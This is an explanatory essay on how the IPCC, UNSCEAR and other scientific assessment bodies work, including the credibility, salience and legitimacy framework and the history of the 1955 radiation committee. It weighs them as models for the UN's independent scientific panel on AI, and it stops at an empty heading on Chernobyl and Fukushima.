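# Environmental and health assessment bodies as models for AI science panels

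## What scientific assessment bodies do

A scientific assessment body is an organisation that gathers what researchers know about a public problem, judges what the evidence supports, and publishes the result for people who have decisions to make. The best known is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whose reports provide the scientific basis for climate negotiations. Other bodies do similar work on the ozone layer, radiation, biodiversity, cancer and many other medical subjects. In August 2025 the United Nations General Assembly created one for artificial intelligence. Velasco, Fournier-Tombs and colleagues (2025) observe in *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation* that people have often compared it with the IPCC. The comparison is natural but a little hasty, because the older bodies differ a good deal, most of all in how much say governments have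 over the text.

### What counts as an assessment

Clark, Mitchell and Cash, in *Evaluating the Influence of Global Environmental Assessments*, define an assessment as a formal effort "to assemble selected knowledge" and make it public in a form meant to help with decisions. An effort is formal if an outsider can easily tell who took part, what they produced and who issued it. The word "selected" allows for differences in how much assessments cover, and for assessments that carry out new research as well as those that only weigh existing work. They interpret "knowledge" broadly and leave open whether it includes the experience of farmers or Indigenous peoples, which has to be checked for each assessment. They count companies, research laboratories and campaign groups as decision makers, as well as ministries.

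Scientific assessment bodies judge what many research papers show together, including those with conflicting findings, whereas a single paper reports what one team found. Assessment is harder to distinguish from research when an assessment team runs its own studies, but the IPCC and the UN's AI panel both work from existing research.

Everyone, including critics, can read an assessment at the same time and check its reasoning. Private advice can draw on the same papers and reach the same conclusions, but only the client sees it. One example is the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, which the United Nations' *FAQ* on the AI panel describes as a separate internal group advising him and senior UN leaders.

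Assessment is also separate from regulation. An assessment body can estimate how many extra cancers a given dose of radiation causes, but a regulator decides what dose to allow. The usual rule is that assessments should be relevant to policy without prescribing it. This rule is difficult to follow completely because choosing which risks to write about already influences policy a little.

By 2003, large global environmental assessments were under way on at least a dozen issues, although governments could have asked their own scientists instead. Clark and colleagues describe a school of international relations whose scholars expect such joint assessments to fail, because each government assumes that the others release information to gain an advantage. Much of these bodies' elaborate procedure makes more sense as a way to reduce that suspicion than as a way to find the truth, because a government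 that has nominated authors and commented on drafts has less reason to think it is being misled.

### From mandate to publication

Most assessments pass through roughly the same steps, and the rulebook of the IPCC (2013) spells them out in unusual detail.

Work starts with a mandate. A scoping meeting drafts an outline of the proposed report, and the plenary then decides whether to go ahead, with what scope, timetable and budget. The plenary is the meeting of member governments, which also sets the body's rules. (IPCC documents call this meeting "the Panel", which is confusing, because the scientists who write the reports do not sit on it as authors.)

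Governments and observer organisations then nominate experts, and a smaller elected committee, the bureau of the working group concerned, selects among them. The bureau can also choose people whom nobody nominated, based on their publications. It must aim for a range of scientific views and regions, a balance of men and women, and a mix of newcomers and experienced participants.

The authors then draft the report, mostly by synthesizing existing work. They must record any minority view that has significant scientific support, along with its arguments, and state their confidence in a calibrated vocabulary. They should give priority to peer-reviewed work, which other specialists vetted before a journal published it. They may also use grey literature (reports, preprints and company documents that appear outside peer-reviewed journals), but they then have an extra duty to check its quality. Newspapers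 generally do not qualify, and the rules exclude blogs and social media.

The IPCC reviews its draft reports in two rounds. Outside experts comment on the first draft, normally for eight weeks and for at least six unless the plenary decides otherwise. Governments and experts then have at least eight weeks to comment on the second draft. Each chapter has two to four review editors, who may not be among its authors and who check that the authors have properly considered every substantive comment. The IPCC keeps the drafts confidential during review. Once the report is final, it posts them online with the comments and the authors' replies, so anyone can see which objections the authors rejected.

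Approval is the step for which the IPCC is famous, and here the vocabulary matters. Each report has a summary for policymakers, a short text aimed at officials and ministers. Government delegates approve this summary line by line: they go through it in a plenary session, with the scientists who drafted it in the room, until they agree on the wording. The long chapters behind it get only "acceptance", by which governments declare that the material is comprehensive, objective and balanced without having negotiated its sentences. The cover of an accepted report has to state that governments did not approve it in detail. (A middle grade, "adoption", applies to the synthesis reports that combine several volumes, and delegates work through those section by section.)

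The summary has to agree with the chapters, and the authors attend to make sure it does. But the rules also let authors change a chapter after it has been accepted to match the approved summary, provided they list the changes in writing.

In its fact sheet on the process, the IPCC (2024) argues that line-by-line approval makes the summary more direct and less ambiguous. Velasco and colleagues object that the procedure is slow, brings political negotiation into a scientific text, and may let governments soften what they dislike. These claims can all be true, because negotiation can make a sentence both clearer and weaker. Approval also makes the text hard for governments to disown afterwards, though they can still leave the body that produced it. President Trump's memorandum of January 2026, *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (Federal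 Register, 2026), listed the IPCC and its biodiversity counterpart among 66 organisations that the United States was to quit.

### Six bodies compared

The IPCC's arrangement is one of several. The table sets it beside five others whose histories bear on AI.

| Body | Founded | Who appoints the experts | Who approves the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone assessment panels | 1988–90, under the Montreal Protocol | Treaty governments choose the co-chairs, who recruit most of the authors | The panels themselves |
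| UN Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation (UNSCEAR) | 1955 | Each of 31 member states names its own scientists | The committee, which then reports to the General Assembly |
| IPCC | 1988 | Working-group bureaux, mainly from government and observer nominations | Governments: the summary line by line, the chapters by acceptance |
| Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES) | 2012 | A 25-member expert panel, from government and other nominations | Governments, as at the IPCC |
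| World Health Organization (WHO) expert committees | Late 1940s | WHO's Director-General | Each committee |
| International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC) | 1965 | The agency's staff, for each working group | Each working group |

The ozone panels serve the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty phasing out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Separate panels cover the atmospheric science, the effects on health and ecosystems, and the technology and economics of substitutes. They give the treaty's members a full assessment at least every four years.

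UNSCEAR is the oldest of the environmental bodies. It evaluates how much radiation people receive and how that radiation affects them, but it has no power to set limits. The International Atomic Energy Agency and other regulators use its findings to write the standards.

The IPCC has 195 member governments, according to Velasco and colleagues, and covers the physical science of climate change, its impacts and the options for limiting it. IPBES borrowed much of the IPCC's structure. As at the IPCC, its plenary approves the summary line by line but only accepts the chapters, according to IPBES's guide to producing assessments. IPBES differs mainly in giving Indigenous and local knowledge a formal place beside published science.

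WHO expert committees are small groups of outside specialists who meet to consider one subject, such as drug dependence or vaccine standards, and publish a report for which they are responsible. Since the early 1970s, IARC, WHO's cancer agency, has convened working groups to judge whether particular chemicals, foods, jobs and habits can cause cancer. It publishes their conclusions as the *IARC Monographs*.

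Only the IPCC and IPBES have governments negotiate the wording of the summary. At the other four bodies, the experts approve their own text, although at UNSCEAR they do so as members of national delegations.

### The UN AI Panel

The UN General Assembly set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, or UN AI Panel, on 26 August 2025. The Panel's founding text is the four-page resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). The Panel has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity, not as representatives of a government or employer. They assess existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, excluding military uses.

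Under the resolution, the Panel is to produce one summary report a year that is relevant to policy but not prescriptive, and it may write thematic briefs whenever it thinks them necessary. The Panel presents the annual report at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly UN meeting of governments and other interested parties, and its co-chairs can also update the General Assembly up to twice a year. Candidates must disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest when they are nominated, and members must keep disclosing them. The General Assembly may revisit the whole arrangement in 2027.

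An open call for members of the Panel in the autumn of 2025 drew more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries. The Secretary-General chose 40 people from all five UN regions, including a few at large technology companies, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026. The Trump administration objected that the selection lacked transparency, according to the Inquirer. At its first meeting, on 3 March 2026, the Panel elected Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize, as co-chairs.

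The Panel released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, days before the first Global Dialogue in Geneva. The report covers seven domains, from the science of AI to child safety and governance, and its main warning is that safeguards are not keeping pace with what AI can do. The United Nations (2026) expects the first comprehensive report in 2027. The first thematic brief, on AI loss of control, appeared in September with a press release titled *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (United Nations, 2026).

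No plenary approves the findings of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, and UN officials do not review or approve them either. In its preliminary report, the panel (2026) claims only a "broad consensus" of its members and does not expect each of them to endorse every point. At the IPCC, by contrast, governments agree on every line of the summary.

At the IPCC and IPBES, the plenary writes the rules on conflicts of interest, review and decision-making. The UN AI Panel has no plenary, so it has to write its own rules, as Oweke points out in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, recalls that the bloc wanted governments to keep a loose administrative link to the Panel. Richer countries opposed any such link. The resolution ended up vague because governments could not agree on anything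 more specific.

The other large difference is speed. Oweke puts an IPCC cycle at six to seven years and an IPBES one at three. The IPCC's two review rounds take at least fourteen weeks under its ordinary rules. The UN AI Panel had seventeen weeks between its first meeting and its first report, so the same rounds would have left it at most three weeks for writing and revising. A panel could fit both rounds into a yearly report, with little time to spare, but not into a brief on a recent incident.

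The IPCC's rules on sources would also constrain an AI panel. The preliminary report cites blog posts from Google, the research group Epoch AI and METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. An IPCC author could not cite these posts. But some of the most useful measurements of new AI systems appear in blog posts, often from the companies that built the systems, and a panel that ignored them would be working from old evidence.

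### The International AI Safety Report

Before the UN AI Panel was created, governments at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 backed a shared report on the science of AI safety, and the UK commissioned Bengio to chair it. According to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* page, an interim version came out in May 2024 and the first full edition in January 2025. A second edition followed in 2026. The report covers only the safety of general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can do many kinds of task, while the UN AI Panel also has to cover benefits and wider social effects.

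In *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, Bengio names the IPCC as the report's inspiration, and experts from 30 countries, the European Union and the UN sit on its advisory panel. They advise the chair but do not negotiate the text line by line for their governments, so the report resembles the IPCC more in breadth of participation than in procedure. Bengio also co-leads the UN AI Panel, which cites the report's 2026 edition when it describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments can act before the evidence is good, or wait for it and perhaps act too late.

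On paper, then, the UN AI Panel looks more like a WHO expert committee than like the IPCC, because an outside authority appoints its members as individuals and they answer for their own text. Whether that is a strength depends on what makes users find an assessment credible, relevant and fair. The older bodies have decades of experience with this, some of it painful. The remaining questions are which features of their design worked, under what conditions, and whether those conditions hold for AI.

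## Credibility, salience and legitimacy

The most widely used account of why people heed some assessments and ignore others comes from the Global Environmental Assessment project, a research programme that Harvard hosted from the mid-1990s. Eckley reports in *Designing effective assessments* that by 2001 the project's researchers had examined more than a dozen assessment processes, on subjects from ozone depletion to chemicals, and written over 30 papers about them. Eckley's report is from a workshop that the project held with the European Environment Agency.

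Clark and colleagues recall that their team first expected a report's content, and the ties between its authors and its users, to explain most of its influence. They were especially interested in how institutions make their science believable. The first round of case studies changed this view in two ways. In almost every case, the influence came from the long process of meeting, arguing and explaining that surrounded the report, so the report itself was the wrong thing to study. Getting the science right was also not enough, because users had to find the assessment useful and fair.

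### Three judgements that users make

The project defines credibility as a user's belief that an assessment's claims are scientifically sound. Salience is a user's belief that the assessment bears on decisions the user must make (later writers often call this "relevance"). Legitimacy is a user's belief that the assessors worked fairly and took account of the people concerned.

Eckley explains each term through examples of failure. An assessment loses credibility if a user thinks that a laboratory measurement was wrong, or that an atmospheric model left out a crucial process. It lacks salience if an official deciding on rules for power stations asks for a study of acidification and receives an account of how pollutants travel. It lacks legitimacy if a less powerful country finds that a supposedly global assessment ignored its interests. An assessment can fail in one of these ways without failing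 in the others. For example, the official who received the account of pollutant transport may have no complaint about its science.

All three definitions deliberately refer to a user, because Clark and colleagues treat credibility, salience and legitimacy as judgements that particular people make about an assessment, rather than as properties of the assessment itself. Atmospheric chemists may find a report credible while a coastal planner finds it useless and a ministry distrusts it because its officials know none of the authors. It is therefore incomplete to call an assessment "legitimate" without specifying who considers it so.

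Cash, Clark and colleagues (2002), in *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries*, add that people on different sides of a boundary value credibility, salience and legitimacy differently. The boundary may lie between science and policy, between two disciplines, or between a global body and a village. Their cases include American water management and North Atlantic fisheries. Later writers mostly cite a 2003 article by Cash and others for the same framework.

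### From judgement to influence

Most users of an assessment cannot check the science. A minister cannot rerun a climate model, and neither can most scientists in other fields. Scientists trust one another partly because they share norms of rigour and partly because replication and peer review expose people who break them. The US National Academies' *Major Challenges to Achieving an Effective Assessment Process* contrasts scientists with everyone else involved in environmental politics, who may not share those grounds for trust and who judge a risk by how much they trust the institution or its process. So it matters a great deal who chose the assessment's authors and who could comment on the drafts, although neither shows whether a given claim is true.

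An assessment can influence people only by changing what they believe, and a user who finds it unsound, irrelevant or rigged has a reason not to change their beliefs. The theory's central claim is therefore that a user must judge an assessment to have some minimum level of credibility, salience and legitimacy before it will influence them. The minimum differs between users and changes over time.

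If credibility, salience and legitimacy each have a threshold, a body cannot make up for poor legitimacy with excellent science. Another round of peer review will not persuade a government that believes its rivals picked the authors. Reaching all three thresholds is necessary for influence but does not guarantee it. Clark and colleagues note that decision makers also ignore new information when they are already firmly committed to a goal, when the issue seems too minor for their attention, or when they expect other parties to respond only to power.

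The designer of an assessment can use its rules to influence whether people judge it credible, salient and legitimate. Clark, Mitchell and colleagues (2002), in *Information as Influence*, single out the rules on who takes part, how the assessment frames the problem, and what it covers. However, a rule that improves one of these judgements often worsens another.

Close ties to the body that commissions an assessment can make the assessment more salient but less credible. The National Academies' committee wanted that body to help set the assessment's goals and scope, since isolated scientists tend to answer questions that decision-makers haven't asked. But when the body appears to control the work, people stop seeing the result as credible or fair. The committee recommended an explicit boundary between the commissioning body and the scientists, above all during review. Breadth also creates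 a conflict between salience and credibility. A broad assessment includes more of the effects that matter to decisions. For example, one study of acidification in Europe put the cost of action much higher when it left out the side benefits for the climate. But a broad assessment also has to combine mature sciences such as atmospheric physics with less settled methods such as scenario analysis, which may reduce its credibility.

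The choice of people sets credibility against legitimacy. An assessment can recruit the best scientists and shield them from politics, or it can include people with less expertise whom the relevant governments and industries trust. Selection on publication record alone would probably favour rich countries, while reserved places for every region reassure those who would otherwise be absent, perhaps at some cost in specialist knowledge. (The UN Secretary-General faced a version of this choice when filling the UN AI Panel.)

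Salience and legitimacy conflict when an assessment has several audiences. A report built around one ministry's pending decision is very useful to that ministry, but it gives everyone else grounds to suspect that its authors were working for the ministry. Consulting everyone removes the suspicion, but the report may then cover too many questions to help with any of them, or arrive after the decision.

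Sarkki, Niemelä and colleagues (2014), in *Balancing credibility, relevance and legitimacy*, identified four more practical tensions in bodies that advise on biodiversity. Advisers have to balance speed against quality, a clear message against a full account of the uncertainty, and offering what they know against answering what officials ask. Researchers who spend time on advice also have less time for their other work. The right balance can shift as a policy develops, because officials may find an account of the uncertainty more useful early on and a clear message more useful later.

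Sometimes one measure makes an assessment both more credible and more legitimate. For example, an assessment of how climate change will affect a fishing region needs the knowledge of people who fish there, both to get the facts right and to treat those people fairly.

### Rain forecasts in Zimbabwe

In 2006 the project published a book with nine case studies. In one, Anthony Patt asked why some farmers in Zimbabwe used seasonal rainfall forecasts when planting and others did not. The forecasts are based on global assessments of El Niño, a recurrent warming of the tropical Pacific that shifts rainfall in many parts of the world. The comparison is useful for the theory because the underlying science was the same for all the farmers, so differences in use had to come from their circumstances or from how the forecast reached them.

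A farmer who learns from a forecast that a dry season is likely can choose a seed variety that yields less but needs less water, sow at a different time or density, and change how much fertilizer to apply. But farmers often don't trust forecasts enough to use them. Patt's *Evaluating the value of seasonal climate forecasts for subsistence farmers* lists farmers' experience of past forecasts as the first obstacle. Events in Zimbabwe after the 1997–98 season, and in Brazil some years earlier, suggested that a single perceived error could lower trust for years. A seasonal forecast gives odds, so decent rain after a warning of probable drought does not show that the forecasters were wrong. But a farmer who heard only the word "drought" and planted accordingly will reasonably feel misled.

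Patt's team later tried a remedy, combining radio forecasts with workshops where farmers could meet and ask questions (NASA Earth Observatory, 2005). For the 2002–03 and 2003–04 seasons, the team compared each farmer's harvest with that farmer's own past yields. Farmers who used the forecasts did better, and this participatory communication was the main factor in whether they used them.

The farmers chose whether to use the forecasts, so some of the difference in harvests may reflect differences between those who did and those who did not. Comparing each farm with its own history reduces this problem but does not remove it. A single workshop can explain what the odds mean, connect them to local planting decisions and let farmers argue back. This makes workshops a good tool, but their success cannot show which of the three judgements had kept farmers from using the forecasts, or whether all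 of them had.

### The Villach climate conference

In another chapter, Wendy Torrance asks why a conference at Villach, Austria, in October 1985 had so much influence when earlier assessments had so little. Many people credit the conference with moving climate change from science into international politics. The UN Environment Programme, the World Meteorological Organization and the International Council of Scientific Unions sponsored it.

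Torrance had first worked on the question under the name Wendy Franz. In *The Development of an International Agenda for Climate Change*, Franz (1997) compared the 1985 findings with those of earlier assessments on how much warming a doubling of carbon dioxide would cause, when it would come, how much other gases contributed, and what governments ought to do. Franz also interviewed participants and traced how the conclusions spread afterwards.

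The science had changed little. The conference expected a doubling of carbon dioxide to warm the planet by 1.5 to 4.5 °C, the same range that the US National Academy of Sciences had given in 1979. The report prepared for the conference gave a wider range than this, and it projected a slower rise in carbon dioxide than the sponsors' previous assessment had. That assessment, from a 1980 meeting also held at Villach, had called for more research and judged it premature to plan for managing carbon dioxide.

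The 89 scientists who met in 1985 reached a very different conclusion about policy. They warned that past climate was no longer a good guide for long-term projects and that governments' energy choices could strongly affect future warming, and they advised the sponsors to consider a global treaty if necessary.

Franz offers several reasons for the change. When methane, CFCs and other gases were included, the equivalent of doubled carbon dioxide could arrive by about 2030 rather than late in the next century. Climate specialists had known for some years that these gases mattered. A US National Research Council report had covered them in 1983, yet in 1984 the American meteorologist Thomas Malone still urged Congress to show "caution not panic". But the Villach meeting also included engineers and government scientists who had not worked on climate, and the date shocked them. Jill Jäger, who took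 part, recalled a sudden sense that large changes could happen within their lifetimes.

The participants also attended as individuals, so no ministry had to answer for what they recommended. Seven months earlier, governments had adopted a convention to protect the ozone layer, which made a climate treaty look possible. Malone, who was at Villach too, now said it was time to start framing one.

In the project's terms, credibility stayed roughly where it was and salience rose, partly because of a diplomatic success unrelated to the assessment's design. Luck also helped later. The organisers made little effort to publicise their conclusions, but the UN commission led by Gro Harlem Brundtland based the climate passages of its much-reprinted 1987 report almost entirely on them. A follow-up conference in Toronto in June 1988 happened to coincide with a severe American heat wave, and so many reporters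 came that the organisers had to add press rooms. Scientists who had continued the Villach work had suggested that keeping warming to a tolerable rate might take a cut of up to 66 per cent in carbon dioxide emissions. The conference kept their idea of a target but called for a cut of about 20 per cent by 2005.

The case fits the theory less well on legitimacy. Officials from the US Department of Energy went home and complained loudly that the Villach group was unrepresentative and that government officials had not prepared its report. They were objecting to the same independence that let the scientists speak boldly. Their complaints brought the report more attention in Washington than it would otherwise have had. After a dispute between agencies, the United States settled on supporting an intergovernmental panel of scientists nominated by governments, which became the IPCC.

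Villach had a large effect on American policy even though an important part of the American government thought it illegitimate. A defender of the theory can fairly answer that the thresholds apply separately to each user, and that Villach met them for Brundtland's commission but not for the Department of Energy. But this answer does not cover cases where people act because an assessment alarmed them rather than because it persuaded them.

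### Testing the theory

Clark and colleagues, who led the project, say that their book explores propositions and does not test hypotheses, and that they chose cases to broaden their understanding and prepare for later tests. They had only one or two cases for some of their suggestions, such as that an assessment's influence depends on how much competing information users have.

Their definition of influence makes testing harder. At first they looked for governments that had changed their policies or behaviour, then widened the search to include changes in who takes part in a debate, what those people believe and how they describe the problem. The wider definition is sensible because assessments often work slowly and indirectly, but it makes it difficult to find an assessment that had no influence at all. Eckley adds that the project never settled on one definition of effectiveness and found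 it easier to work backwards from failures, sorting what had gone wrong into three groups. This method can produce a good list of pitfalls, but it cannot show how many successful assessments fell into the same ones.

The three judgements are also hard to measure. Heink, Marquard and colleagues (2015), in *Conceptualizing credibility, relevance and legitimacy for evaluating the effectiveness of science–policy interfaces*, call the concepts hazy and point out that people use them with different meanings. Users add to the difficulty because, as the National Academies' committee observed, people in environmental disputes commonly present disagreements about values as disagreements about facts. A company facing an expensive rule may say that the science is weak, and a survey would record low credibility when the real objection is the cost. If this happens often, the causal order in the theory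 is partly backwards, because users reject the conclusion first and then find fault with the assessment.

Dunn and Laing (2017), in *Policy-makers perspectives on credibility, relevance and legitimacy (CRELE)*, interviewed more than seventy policy-makers about urban water and concluded that these three criteria mainly reflect scientists' views. They propose applicability, comprehensiveness, timing and accessibility instead. Applicability and timing closely resemble salience, but none of the four is obviously about fairness. That may be because officials who run a city's water supply rarely fear that a foreign rival has written the evidence, whereas delegates to a treaty negotiation often do. Seventy interviews in one sector cannot establish how widely this result applies, but they suggest that the legitimacy threshold is sometimes so low that users hardly notice it.

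Others keep the framework and adjust it. Sarkki, Tinch and colleagues (2015), in *Adding ‘iterativity’ to the credibility, relevance, legitimacy*, propose a fourth attribute to capture how advice changes over repeated rounds. The case of the Zimbabwean farmers, who remembered one bad forecast for years, supports adding it. Haas (2017), in *The Epistemic Authority of Solution-Oriented Global Environmental Assessments*, treats legitimacy as the most important attribute when an assessment compares solutions. This seems plausible, since comparing solutions usually means comparing who will pay for them. The National Academies' committee had already found that assessments of impacts, which involve weighing costs and risks to different groups, had gained much less acceptance than assessments of physical processes.

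The book's own cases leave it unclear how much an assessment's design matters. Torrance's chapter on Villach and Stacy VanDeveer's on acid rain in Central and Eastern Europe both attribute growing influence largely to political context and not to changes in the assessments. Powerful users can also change the design themselves. The American officials who disliked Villach thought it had little legitimacy, and their government helped to create a replacement with different rules. India had no comparable remedy, although Frank Biermann found that global assessments had far less influence there than in rich countries. The framework, which describes how users judge an assessment, does little to explain which users get to redesign one.

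The theory is more popular than the evidence for it warrants. In *Under what conditions is science considered relevant and authoritative in policymaking?*, a British Academy report written after the COVID-19 pandemic, Oliver and Pearce state that perceived salience, credibility and legitimacy determine whether evidence gets used. They cite the 2003 article by Cash and others for this claim.

More recently, *Quality Management in Science Advice* (Buntfuß and König, 2026) used the three terms to examine two early pieces of advice from Austria's council for science, technology and innovation. Buntfuß and König work for the council's secretariat. One piece of advice was a set of recommendations in twelve fields for the next government. The new council started drafting it almost at once, without outside experts or regular feedback from the ministries. The secretariat later looked for literature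 to support the finished text and added the references as endnotes. In retrospect, the staff thought the advice was sensible but not very relevant to decision-makers, and they saw no effect on policy. The other piece of advice answered a ministry's request for a second opinion on an evaluation of a medical faculty.

Buntfuß and König conclude that a body which neglects credibility, salience or legitimacy at the start has to justify itself later. Their evidence is thin, as they acknowledge. One author recounted both cases from memory while the other took notes, and they did not ask the ministries what they thought. Since the three terms refer to what users believe, a study of how the producers saw their own work cannot test the thresholds. A proper test would ask the users of many assessments for their judgements before anyone knew which assessments had succeeded, and none of these studies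 does that. Buntfuß and König acknowledge Heink and colleagues' complaint that the terms are vague when used for evaluation. They value the framework more as a structured way to examine how an advisory body produces and manages the quality of its advice.

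## Keeping assessment apart from rule-making: the UN radiation committee

Giving the people who write an assessment no power over the decisions that follow can make it easier to trust. The UN Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation (UNSCEAR) has worked this way since the 1950s. It assesses the risks of radiation and leaves other bodies to set exposure limits.

Assessing radiation risks and setting limits call for different kinds of judgement. Physicists and doctors who can estimate the extra cancers from a dose have no special authority on whether X-rays, electricity or a nuclear deterrent justify those cancers. If one committee did both jobs, a government that disliked a limit would have a reason to attack the science behind it, and members who wanted a strict or lax limit would have a reason to skew their estimates. Velasco and colleagues credit the separation with keeping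 UNSCEAR neutral and trusted through decades of geopolitical tension. They also note that it leaves UNSCEAR dependent on others to act on its findings and unable to weigh a technology's benefits or compare policies.

### From the Bravo test to resolution 913

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, code-named Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. The explosion was about two and a half times as powerful as its designers had expected. Fallout, the radioactive debris from a nuclear explosion, landed on inhabited islands and on a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*. One of the crew died that September. By early April Jawaharlal Nehru, India's prime minister, was calling for a "standstill" on tests.

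The United States was unwilling to stop testing. But in 1955 it joined India, with Soviet support, in bringing the question of radiation to the UN, as a delegate later recalled in the General Assembly. Australia told the Assembly that there was apparently no cause for alarm so far, but it wanted a worldwide programme of measurement because a hundred years might pass before anyone could assess the genetic effects of artificial radiation.

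Delegates also argued about who would sit on the new committee and what information it could consider. India and the Soviet Union wanted more neutral and communist members, including mainland China. The compromise added Argentina, Belgium, Egypt and Mexico, but not China. One delegate objected in the UN General Assembly that the draft would let the committee consider only information from member states. The General Assembly adopted the final text, *Effects of atomic radiation* (1955), better known as resolution 913 (X), without a vote on 3 December 1955.

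Fifteen states became members, and each appointed its own scientists, as members still do. UNSCEAR's task was to collect and report what was known, and it had no power to make recommendations about weapons tests. Its core funding comes from the UN's regular budget, to which every UN member state contributes, so it does not have to ask the nuclear industry or a few interested governments to pay for its work.

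### Who sets the limits

UNSCEAR's estimates pass through several other bodies before they affect anyone's work. The International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), a non-governmental group of specialists founded in 1928, uses them to recommend dose limits. Its limit for a member of the public is one millisievert a year from planned activities such as running a reactor, not counting natural radiation and medical treatment. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has a formal mandate to write international safety standards, as one of its officials pointed out at UNSCEAR's fiftieth anniversary. National governments then make the law. UNSCEAR itself does not consider the benefits of radiation or methods of protection, according to the UN Information Service's *United Nations Scientific Body still Tracks Radiation 50 Years on* (2006).

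This division between assessment and rule-making arose partly from principle and partly from disputes over jurisdiction. In 1958 the UN Secretary-General suggested that the UN might expand its radiation work, possibly with an international monitoring service or laboratory. The UN General Assembly's *First Committee 1011th Meeting* (1958) records several objections. South Africa wanted safety standards to stay with the IAEA, which had opened the year before. France feared duplication, and the Soviet Union argued that such functions would distract UNSCEAR from its science. The World Health Organization had considered writing its own radiation rules in 1954, but American and Belgian members of its executive board resisted.

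The outcome left the standards with an agency that also exists to promote nuclear energy. Rule-making was therefore still combined with promotion, even though it was separate from assessment, and a critic who trusts UNSCEAR's figures can still distrust the standards based on them.

### Low doses and the 1958 report

The most important scientific question about fallout was whether very small doses of radiation do any harm. One view was that the body repairs the damage below some threshold dose, so fallout from distant tests hurts nobody. The other was that harm is proportional to dose, however small the dose, so any fallout adds some risk. When everyone on Earth receives a dose, the two views imply very different death tolls. If fallout gave each of the roughly three billion people alive at the time a one-in-100,000 chance of a fatal cancer, 30,000 of them would die, whereas none would if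 their doses were below a threshold.

UNSCEAR published its first report on 10 August 1958. The N.Z. Press Association's *Stopping A-Tests Would Benefit Health* quoted it at length the next day. The committee concluded that even the smallest amounts of radiation were liable to cause harmful genetic effects, and "perhaps also somatic" ones, meaning harm to the exposed people themselves. It therefore rejected a threshold for hereditary harm but was much less sure about cancer. Its estimates might be too low, which called for great caution, or might exaggerate the danger of long exposure to low levels. The committee added that a slow rise in radioactivity could do appreciable damage to large populations before anyone could identify radiation as the cause.

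The members agreed on all this but split over paragraph 54 of the final chapter, which dealt with what ought to follow. The Soviet member proposed calling for an immediate end to nuclear tests and lost by ten votes to three, with India and Belgium abstaining. The Soviet Union had announced a pause in its own tests that March, while the Americans and British were still testing, so an immediate halt would have required little of it at the time. An Indian draft describing tests as the main current source of rising contamination failed with five votes in favour, five against and five abstentions. The United States voted for it and the Soviet Union abstained, which is not what one would expect from Cold War loyalties.

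In the text it adopted, the majority stated that every step to reduce people's exposure would benefit health. These steps included avoiding unnecessary medical and industrial exposure and ending contamination from nuclear explosions. The committee added that controlling these sources involved national and international decisions "outside the scope of its work". A reader could take the text as a call to stop testing or as a refusal to make one.

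Each superpower interpreted the report to suit its own position. At the debate that December, the American delegate emphasised the wide margins of uncertainty and the report's usefulness to doctors and safety officials, and did not mention ending tests. The Soviet delegate, Zorin, said that the report had political as well as scientific significance. He read it as showing that continued testing at the current rate could cause 3.75 million cases of leukaemia, bone cancer and serious genetic damage within a generation.

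A total that large depends heavily on harm staying proportional to dose at tiny doses, and Sweden's delegate reported that recent research had cast doubt on this for genetic mutations. The same delegate thought the quarrel over paragraph 54 concerned the committee's terms of reference and did not affect its scientific unanimity. This view seems mostly right, since the separation allowed members to record their disagreement about tests in a footnote and still endorse the same estimates.

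### Shared science or a device to calm the public?

UNSCEAR's admirers describe it as a rare place where scientists from rival powers could work on common data. Yasuhito Sasaki, its chairman in 2006, recalled that governments were at first very hesitant to talk about radiation and that the committee's meetings let them exchange information. The UN Information Service describes the committee's 1958 and 1962 reports as the scientific basis for the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which ended atmospheric tests by the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain. Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA, called UNSCEAR a key instrument in developing international radiation protection standards, according to UN News' *UN committee that seeks to make world safe from radiation*.

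The historian Soraya Boudia interprets the same events more critically, arguing that political leaders used UNSCEAR and similar bodies to restore public trust, and that a committee that would study fallout for years was a way to put off the ban activists wanted. Other historians add that the United States had an interest in surveillance. Intelligence analysts can work out when a rival tested a bomb, and something about how it was built, from the same monitoring-station dust that doctors can use to work out how much radioactive strontium is reaching pasture.

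There is decent evidence that the American weapons establishment was involved in the committee. An official from the biology division of the Atomic Energy Commission, the agency that made America's bombs, told the commission's advisers that he had helped get the resolution passed. In the 1958 debate, the American delegate said the United States had helped set up 94 monitoring facilities in 14 countries and had analysed some 25,000 samples. This help was generous, and it was also useful to the United States for surveillance. That does not show that surveillance was the main purpose, because the United States had already detected the first Soviet bomb from airborne dust in 1949 without a UN committee.

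The charge that UNSCEAR existed to calm people fits its origins better than its output. The committee described fallout as a source of "new and largely unknown hazards", which is unlikely wording for a body meant to reassure the public, and the headline in New Zealand was that stopping tests would benefit health. The evidence that the committee served to delay action on testing is also mixed. The nuclear powers kept testing while it deliberated, but on 22 August 1958, twelve days after the report came out, President Eisenhower offered to suspend American tests.

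The report probably had little to do with that offer. The day before, experts from East and West had concluded in Geneva that a network of monitoring posts could detect violations of a ban, which removed a large American objection. The UN's claim about the 1963 treaty also warrants some skepticism, because it comes from an anniversary press release and the treaty also followed the Cuban missile crisis and years of argument over inspections. The critics are more persuasive about why Washington wanted a committee than about what the committee did once it had its own scientists and data.

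### Chernobyl and Fukushima

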